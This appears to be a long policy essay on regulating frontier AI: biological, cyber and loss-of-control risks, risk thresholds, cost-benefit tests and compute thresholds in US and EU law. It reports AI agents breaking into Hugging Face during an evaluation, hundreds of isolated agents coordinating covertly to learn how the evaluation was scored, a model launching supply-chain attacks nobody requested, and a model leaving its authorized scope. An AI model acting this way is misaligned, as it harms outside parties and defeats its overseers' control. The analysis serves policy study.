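Computer-based studies give very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialties. *ABC-Bench* (2026) went beyond question answering and found that AI agents performed at the level of human experts on biology tasks that also require software skills.

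Laboratory work requires manual skills that are hard to convey in text, which probably explains much of the gap. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Beginners also seem not to use the models to their full potential. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and in Zhang's study the models working alone often beat the beginners using them. Better training or software could therefore raise the risk even without a new model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than beginners because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong.

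Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how much less evidence a developer may have when it decides on a release. The company compared how well its new model, Beam, and Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, helped beginners write a plan for reconstructing a virus, but the participants did no laboratory work. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and had a significant outlier, and concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. A small, noisy sample supports very little, and a comparison between two models cannot show how much either one helps compared with no model.

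The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to beginners. This was a reasonable response, because testing and targeted safeguards are a small burden compared with an epidemic. A modest and uncertain marginal risk is therefore enough to justify them, but not enough to justify prohibiting the models.

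Chemical weapons are a weaker case for intervention, because a poison does not spread from person to person and an attacker has to obtain and handle large quantities of it. They can still cause harm on the scale covered by the state laws, which set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway came near that threshold, killing 13 people and severely injuring about 50. Its perpetrators had trained chemists and a factory, and it is unclear how much of that expertise a model could replace.

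### Cyberattack

Cyberattacks caused severe harm even before AI. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate, much of it to companies that were not its intended target. Most of that damage was repairable, so the case for intervention rests on how severe attacks can be, the harm to third parties and how much frontier models add to the risk.

The cyber risk that frontier models add grew quickly in 2026. Governments had evidence from Anthropic's report on the software flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and from their own tests. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on, in 29.2% of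 runs. Nobody had asked it to attack, and the targets were outside its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs.

The rate of attacks in a simulation doesn't measure the rate against real networks, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. The comparison between the two models is more informative, because the attacks were more than four times as common in the later model. No user requested these attacks, which suggests that filtering users' requests would not be enough.

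Software makers can also prevent cyberattacks by repairing flaws, and defenders can use the same models as attackers to find those flaws. But an AI developer can give defenders access to a model before everyone else, which no software maker can do. The argument for regulating developers is therefore strongest after a new ability appears and before defenders catch up. The Commerce Department's action against Claude Fable 5 in June was a hurried attempt to deal with such a period.

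### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. This risk easily passes the marginal-risk test because it would not exist without the model. It is harder to establish whether the danger is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for serious loss of control, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was to happen later.

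Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was evaluating their cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI determined that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then acted to contain them.

METR published its investigation on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

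The incident shows that agents can harm an outside organization without anyone intending it, and that hundreds of them can coordinate without the developer noticing. It does not show agents resisting shutdown or seeking lasting power, and the damage was far below the level in the state laws. Even so, it is the clearest case for regulating the developer directly, because Hugging Face was not a party to the test and only OpenAI could have kept the agents contained. Ordinary law would let Hugging Face sue for its losses, but that would not improve the next company's containment.

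### Harms that are already happening

Many critics think legislators have their priorities wrong. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harms companies were already causing by exploiting workers, building biased systems and concentrating power. These harms have identifiable victims, can be shown without forecasts, and fall mostly on people with little political influence.

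Discrimination meets several of the tests for intervention. A rejected applicant has no contract with the company that sold the hiring software, and the same software can repeat its error at thousands of employers. But the employer decides how to use the software. A small model can also discriminate as easily as a frontier model, so a law that covers only the largest training runs would miss most of the problem.

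Harm to children is a stronger case for regulating developers. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A death is irreversible, a child cannot judge the product's risks, and the company offering the chatbot controls how it responds. This harm falls short on only one test, the scale of a single event. The Future of Privacy Forum counted five major chatbot bills in Congress as of June 2026. Such bills can cover any company that offers a chatbot, however little computing power it used for training.

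AI models can make fraud easier by making deception easier. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after criminals used AI-generated video to impersonate its staff. Forty such thefts would total $1 billion. A model often cannot distinguish a fraudulent message from an ordinary one, so a bank that delays a suspicious transfer may prevent more fraud than the model's developer can.

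Unlike the other harms, job loss can happen without any wrongdoing. If a cheaper method replaces a worker, the worker loses, but customers gain from lower prices, and a developer could prevent the loss only by withholding something useful. Insurance, retraining and taxes fit this harm better than safety rules. The Great American AI Act draft would have required employers, who know why they are cutting jobs, to give 60 days' notice when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff and to estimate the share of jobs lost to it.

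The critics are right that a harm is no less important because it affects people one at a time. But their argument for putting present harms first depends on the two agendas competing for attention, and the evidence is against that. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Those who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them but no less concerned about bias or misinformation. California's governor also signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks after signing SB 53. Legislators differ from voters, and a committee's time is limited, so some competition probably remains. The better conclusion from the tests is that present harms need their own laws, covering different companies.

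### Resilience instead of rules on models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think governments should mainly build resilience, by which they mean society's ability to withstand harm, whatever its source.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defenses against misuse should be downstream of the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email doesn't have the information to distinguish marketing from a scam, because the harm depends on who receives the email and what happens next. Email filters, browsers and banks have more of this context. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that limiting powerful models to a few companies is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure, since everyone then depends on the same few safeguards. Better software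 security protects against attackers regardless of which model they use, or whether they use one at all.

Resilience has worked well in computer security, where defenders have used each new tool to find and repair flaws faster. The Hugging Face incident supports this approach in one respect, because the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

The argument for relying on downstream defenses is much less convincing for biological weapons. Nobody can update a population's immune systems the way a company updates its software, and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. One of the main defenses is that companies selling synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. *ABC-Bench* found AI agents performing at expert level on tasks that included evading such checks. The checks can improve, but until they do, a developer that blocks dangerous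 help provides protection that the checks may not.

Resilience also leaves open the question of who should pay. Hospitals, volunteers who maintain software, and governments would bear much of the expense of adapting to new models, while developers would collect the revenue. Resilience also offers little protection against an accident during a developer's own test, because the first people outside the company in a position to respond are those the agents have harmed.

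Narayanan and Kapoor reply that rules on one developer do not bind another. Once a capable model is available for download, its safeguards are easy to remove. This is a strong reason to invest in resilience, whatever else a government does. Rules on developers can still help, because a new ability usually appears first in a few companies' models. Keeping it there for a year is useful if others spend that time preparing.

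### How the laws define the harm

California and New York turned these judgments into nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment replaced the RAISE Act's earlier definition with California's. Under both laws, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's model must contribute materially to harm above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

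As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps this structure but changes the part on weapons. The EU AI Act instead defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Its *Article 51* determines which models carry the resulting duties. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers, adds detail.

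| Element | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced | EU AI Act with its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | "Significant impact", with no figure |
| Single incident required | Yes | Yes | No |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help; no cyber weapons | Help that is "not publicly available"; includes cyber weapons | Significantly easier or more damaging attacks |
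| Cyberattack that a person directs | Not covered | Covered if it involves a cyber weapon | Covered if large and sophisticated |
| Model evading control | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Manipulation of large groups | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Fall in share values | Excluded | Excluded | Not addressed |

The row on directed cyberattacks shows the most important gap in the state laws. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to shut down a chain of hospitals, and more than 50 patients die. If the gang directs the model at each step, California's definition does not cover the risk, because its clause on cyberattacks applies only when no person meaningfully oversees the model. The definition would apply if the model carried out the attack by itself, even though the harm would be the same. The FRONTIER Act would close most of this gap by adding cyber weapons to its list.

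The term "expert-level" causes a similar problem. In the biology trial, the clearest gain was in a basic skill, growing cells. A model that teaches beginners such skills may make an attack more likely without giving any help an expert would need.

All three American texts apply a marginal-risk test, excluding information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Under that qualification, risk is measured against a world without foundation models, so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's. The FRONTIER Act's weapons clause weakens this rule because it covers only help that is "not publicly available" and does not repeat the qualification. A developer could argue that anything Kimi K3 will explain is publicly available, which would make Reflection's comparison a legal defense.

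The European code lets a developer avoid some duties by showing that its model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. This rule prevents developers from building a long chain of models in which each relies on the last and none has been fully assessed.

The single-incident rule excludes most of the harms that are already happening. Ten thousand separate thefts of $200,000 each would total $2 billion and still not count. The American texts also exclude lawful federal government activity, which includes much military use. Because these texts count damage to property, a billion dollars in sales lost to an attack may not qualify unless the business also loses data or equipment.

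The EU's definition is broader. Developers who sign the code must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, and the code's examples include discrimination, privacy, public mental health and sexual images of children. Under the code, a risk is more likely to count as systemic if it is irreversible or develops quickly, though neither is essential.

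Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models. The definition may therefore exclude discrimination that is just as likely with an older or smaller model, leaving other parts of the Act to cover it. The Act also sets no numerical threshold for a significant impact, and each developer that signs the code of practice writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

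## Deciding how much risk is too much

After legislators name the harm they want to prevent, someone must decide how likely that harm can be before a developer has to add safeguards or hold a model back. Every release carries some risk, so a company that releases a model accepts some level of it, even if nobody has written that level down. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for writing it down in advance, because a company that has already built a model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable.

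Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A model can cross a capability threshold and still pose little risk, for example because few people want to misuse it or its safeguards stop them. The thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by 2024 were all capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues observed that the companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause a disaster and paid less attention to how likely one was.

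### How a threshold works

The drafter of a threshold has to define it, say how to measure a model against it, attach a consequence and name who decides.

A risk limit needs a defined scope and period as well as a number. A limit that covers fewer kinds of accident has to be stricter, because each kind is only part of the total. The US space-launch industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year. A twelve-month limit for AI would suit a company's planning cycle, but it could miss a weapon that takes several years to build. When AI worsens an existing danger, the limit should apply to the absolute increase, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths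 from shark attacks.

Capability thresholds and risk thresholds differ most in how they are measured. A developer can test what a model can do, but to estimate risk, it also has to know how many people would misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society is prepared. Developers know the most about their models and governments know the most about potential attackers, so neither has all the information.

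A developer that crosses a threshold might face a requirement short of a ban, such as adding safeguards, running more tests, notifying its board or obtaining a regulator's permission. The drafter also has to name who decides, because that person or body will interpret any ambiguous result.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the latter. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a government accepts an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, and expects ten serious attempts a year. A model may then add at most 1 in 100,000 to each attempt's chance of success. The developer sets the capability threshold at the test score where a model without safeguards would exceed that limit. If safeguards deny help to 99 of every 100 attempts, the developer can release a model that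 adds up to 1 in 1,000 to the chance of success of each attempt that gets past them.

Starting from risk helps a company treat different dangers consistently. Without a common unit, it may unknowingly accept a much larger danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. A limit on risk also lets developers choose the cheapest safeguards that meet it. But past incidents provide little data for estimating risk, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate. To reduce this bias, separate assessors can estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody controls the final figure. This makes deliberate distortion harder, but the assessors' errors multiply. If five assessors each estimate their stage at half its true probability, the combined estimate is one thirty-second of the true figure.

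### The limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in other industries have used numerical limits for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every twenty years on average.

British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth. Critics say this principle is vague and can stifle innovation, but it requires operators to take cheap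 precautions even when a plant already meets the upper limit.

US nuclear regulators use their safety goals less directly, to judge whether existing plants need new general requirements. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar role for numerical risk thresholds in AI. The people writing the rules would use them as a guide, but the thresholds alone would not determine whether each model could be released.

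Legislators can't simply borrow a number from these industries. Many regulators use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million per year, but their limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people vary widely. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat an annual probability above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set the limit at 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few worked them out from costs and benefits.

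AI also lacks the engineering data behind the aviation figure. A failure rate of one in a billion is too low to measure by watching planes fly, so engineers measure how often parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for models, and an attacker whose first method fails will try another.

### Who draws the line for AI

Under California's SB 53, large developers decide how much risk is too much. A large developer's safety framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and the state can penalize a developer that does not follow its framework. But no official can reject a threshold for being too lax. Developers understand their models best and can change a threshold as soon as they learn it is wrong, though they can also change one because it has become inconvenient.

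The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would leave the decision to the developer but add regulatory minimums. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, including the part on thresholds, and would have to review them every year. The bill does not state whether the department could set a numerical threshold, but its wording seems to allow it. The bill refers to "risk thresholds", but developers would use them to assess whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", so most of them would probably be capability thresholds.

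Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer writes criteria for how much risk is acceptable. These criteria define tiers of risk based on its models' capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer must allow a safety margin for errors in its tests, and it may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | EU Code of Practice |
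|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threshold | Developer | Developer, within minimums set by the Commerce Department | Developer, within the code's criteria |
| Who can object that it is too lax | No official | Licensed assessor, for the largest developers; Commerce Department through its minimums | European Commission's AI Office |
| What follows if a model crosses it | Whatever the framework provides | Developer reviews its safeguards and decides on release | Developer must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before proceeding |

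All three have the company write the first draft, and none sets a limit on probability. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate authority to set a risk threshold, because the people exposed to the risk did not choose the developer. A regulator that set one now would have to rely on very uncertain estimates, but developers rely on them too.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

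The FRONTIER Act would have an outside assessor judge whether each of the largest developers achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model will bring $5 billion of benefits in a year and could cause an accident that does $100 billion of harm. The model passes a cost-benefit test if the chance of the accident is below 1 in 20, the point at which the expected harm equals the benefit. At 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the model passes easily, but at 1 in 10 it is $10 billion and the model fails.

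Now suppose the developer estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000, an outside expert estimates it at 1 in 10, and the assessor finds both estimates equally credible. Their ordinary average is 5.05%, which gives an expected harm of $5.05 billion, so the model narrowly fails. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the higher estimate. That mean is 1%, which gives an expected harm of $1 billion, so the model passes comfortably. The ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected harm if either estimate might be correct, but the bill does not specify a method. A drafter could avoid the problem by requiring the model to pass even on the highest credible estimate, though this would also reject some safe models.

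By contrast, a fixed limit such as the one for British transport would cap the probability of the same accident at 1 in 10,000 per year, assuming it would kill 1,000 people.

| Annual chance of the accident | Expected harm | Benefit test | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | Fails | Fails |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | Passes | Fails |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Passes | Fails |
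| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | Passes | Passes |

The two standards give opposite answers for every probability between 1 in 20 and 1 in 10,000, which is a very wide range.

The argument for the benefit test is that refusing a model means losing its benefits. If the probability of the accident is 1 in 5,000, a government using the fixed limit would give up $5 billion of benefits to avoid an expected harm of $20 million. If those benefits include new medicines, people may die because the government refused the model. The fixed limit can also be too lenient. A model with only $2 million of benefits and a 1 in 20,000 chance of the same accident would meet the limit, even though its expected harm is $5 million.

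Shipping offers a partial precedent for weighing benefits against risks. Its regulators worked out how much social benefit justifies the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation, chosen because of its good statistics and excellent safety record, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would work for AI, since it would omit much of the value of scientific advances.

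The fixed limit's main advantage is that it protects people who do not share in the benefits. Under the benefit test, a model worth $50 billion could have almost a 1 in 2 chance of causing the $100 billion accident and still pass, because the test weighs customers' gains and strangers' losses equally. With a fixed limit, assessors also do not have to forecast a model's benefits, which may be as hard to predict as its dangers.

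A limit on the annual chance of an accident still requires regulators to estimate that chance, and a stricter limit is harder to verify. If the chance is the same every year, about 60 years without an accident would give 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 20. The same confidence for 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years. A regulator would therefore have to judge compliance from risk models and expert opinion. In practice, a strict limit would mean refusing any AI model whose developer could not make a convincing argument for its safety. Some people would consider this the limit's main benefit, while others would consider it effectively a ban.

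### What the benefit test leaves out

The FRONTIER Act's definition makes the test easier to pass in ways its sponsors may not have intended. It compares all of a model's anticipated benefits with its catastrophic risk alone, so fraud, discrimination and other smaller harms do not count against the model. The bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information also applies to risks but not to benefits. A developer could apparently count the full value of its model's work even if a competitor's model could do the same work for the same customers.

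The benefit test also does not require developers to make cheap safety improvements once a model's benefits outweigh its risk. For example, a $10 million safeguard that halved the $5 billion model's 1 in 100 chance of the accident would prevent $500 million of expected harm, fifty times its cost. The ALARP principle would require this safeguard even though the model already passes the benefit test.

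A better standard would combine the approaches. It would set a limit on the probability of harm that no benefit could justify exceeding, and below that limit it would require developers to adopt safeguards that are worth their cost. It would still be hard to measure whether a risk exceeds the limit. The safeguard requirement would be easier to apply, because an assessor who can't say whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 may still be able to tell that an inexpensive safeguard would reduce it.

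Supporters of the bill value its flexibility. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification, points out that the bill would hold developers and assessors to one public standard while letting assessors improve their methods. Flexibility is a good reason not to write test procedures into law, but it is a weaker defense of the benefit test, because Congress could state how much risk is acceptable and still leave the methods open.

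Critics focus on who applies the test. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the nonprofit's president, Brad Carson, objected that the bill leaves the initial cost-benefit decision to companies with a strong incentive to release risky models. He gave the bill credit for letting the government halt a deployment. But such an order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, so failing the benefit test would not be enough. The bill's list of punishable violations includes refusing to hire an assessor or to give one access, but not failing the test.

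The standard may still change. Representative Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19 but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### How the companies' own thresholds have held

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, matched levels of model capability with safeguards. The company pledged to pause development if a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

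Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the world could become less safe. That may well be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that if companies take their competitors' expected models into account, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later in 2026, so the title of the newsletter Transformer's February article on the change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, overstates the matter a little. However, most of those pauses followed security incidents, and pausing after an incident does not show that a company would pause because of a test result alone.

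The change is evidence for a legal threshold, because a law that binds every developer in a market removes much of the competitive reason to abandon it. Developers would still face competition from abroad. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publicly justify any significant change to its published framework within 30 days, but the developer could still weaken a threshold unless the Commerce Department's minimum requirements prevented it.

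Applying a threshold requires judgment even when the threshold doesn't change. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two statements are compatible, because a model can help experts considerably without enabling them to make a new kind of weapon. But an outsider would need to see much of Anthropic's evidence to check where it drew that distinction.

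OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level for cyber capabilities. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). It designated Astra Critical on September 1 and began releasing it two days later.

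Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not rule out release. The company limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). In this case the Critical threshold worked roughly as designed, since OpenAI acted before it was certain that the model had reached it and then restricted access.

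ARI's objection to the FRONTIER Act applies here too, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether its safeguards were good enough and profited from the release. Astra carried out the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks while OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off, which indicates how much depends on OpenAI's judgment of those safeguards. OpenAI also plans to loosen them and widen access through a program called Daybreak, so the restrictions that justified the release in September may not last.

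OpenAI has also held a model back. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. A developer can therefore choose to stop even a scheduled release, but no US law required OpenAI to do so, and a competitor with the same test results could have released the model.

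## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Legislators have to decide which developers to cover before anyone knows how dangerous a particular model is, so they use something they can measure early as a stand-in for danger.

Legislators have mainly considered four measures for deciding which developers and models to cover. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do. Revenue is a proxy for how widely people use a company's products and whether the company can afford to comply. Spending on AI development shows that a company is trying to build a frontier model, even if it has nothing to sell yet. Test results come closest to measuring danger, but a developer can only test a model that exists. Legislators also have to decide whether crossing a threshold brings a single model or the whole company under the law.

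The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26, as do the FRONTIER Act and a failed Utah bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The tenfold difference matters most to smaller companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that renting chips for the main training run would cost about $7 million at the European threshold and $70 million at the American one.

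### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

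Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^24. That is just below the European threshold and about one-eleventh of the American one. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would cross the European threshold.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, and only those count when estimating training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold.

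The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. A company that rents out chips can use this method to check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

Lawmakers disagree about which computing to count. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers improve a model with further rounds of training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring the computing again each time would be very burdensome. They also considered the later rounds, which usually use about 1% as much computing as pre-training, too small to matter. The EU AI Act's recitals include the later rounds, along with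 the computing used to generate artificial training data. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but does not mention artificial data.

These choices can determine whether a law covers a model. By 2025, some observers estimated that the later rounds of training made up 10% to 20% of a model's total training compute. If the share were 15% for the 100-billion-parameter model, its total would be about 1.06 × 10^25 operations. The law would then cover the model under the European count but not under Heim and Koessler's.

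### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds largely because a developer can estimate in advance how much compute a training run will use, so a law can require precautions such as protection against theft while training is still under way. A threshold based on the number of users takes effect only after release. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer could adjust a model to score lower on a particular test without making it much less useful, but cutting its training compute would normally make it worse at everything.

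A compute threshold also exempts most small companies without regulators having to check their finances, since few can afford a very large run. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that legislators could coordinate such a threshold with rules on computing hardware.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a crude measure of risk. In general, more compute makes a model better at predicting its training data, better prediction makes it more capable, and greater capability makes it more dangerous, but none of these links is reliable. They would therefore use compute only to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would determine which safeguards a model needs. Koessler and colleagues likewise oppose using compute alone for high-stakes decisions.

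Other laws also use rough filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, although a smaller platform may be more harmful. When a compute threshold is used as a filter, covering harmless models is not a serious problem, because they only have to go through some tests. But a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't have to be tested at all.

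### How a fixed threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find more efficient training methods, because a given ability takes less compute each year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, which is close to what the research institute Epoch AI has estimated for language models, an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes about 4 × 10^24 three years later (10^26 ÷ 27). The compute required falls below the lower European threshold after little more than two years.

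Chips become cheaper and the largest training runs grow. The next table assumes that the largest run starts at 10^26 and grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler reported for the period since 2010. It also assumes that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years.

| Years after the law | Compute for the ability that first took 10^26 | Largest training run | Cost of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
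| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $70 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | $50 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | $36 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 | $26 million |

After three years, the threshold fails to cover new models that are as capable as those it was written for. It also covers models trained with 1/64 of the compute used for the largest ones, by companies that may have spent only $26 million to train one.

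Whether to lower or raise the threshold depends on what the law is for. If legislators are worried about a particular ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a virus, the threshold has to fall as developers need less compute to train a model that has it. It has to rise with the largest training runs if the aim is to watch for abilities that no model has had before. Heim and Koessler note that it should also rise if models above the threshold turn out to pose little risk, or if society becomes better at withstanding attacks. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long, so a legislature with both concerns needs a rising threshold for studying new models and a separate rule, perhaps based on test results, for abilities already known to be dangerous.

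### What training compute misses

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the most detailed argument against compute thresholds. In September 2024, just before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model to reason before answering. It did better on many tasks when given more time. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

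Training compute does not include the computing a model uses while answering. A company could also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and the group might be more dangerous than a single large model that the law covers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that larger pre-training runs require scarce chips and energy, which a government can track, and that their size roughly predicts how capable the model will be. Regulators would lose both advantages if pre-training became less important.

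Heim and Koessler foresaw in May 2024 that pre-training might come to matter less, but expected any change to be gradual. Four months later, o1 showed that a different method could produce a large improvement. This weakens their case but doesn't defeat it, because the companies with the largest training runs can also afford the most reasoning time. In practice, compute still identifies the biggest developers, but it is less reliable for smaller models that imitate or improve on the work of larger ones.

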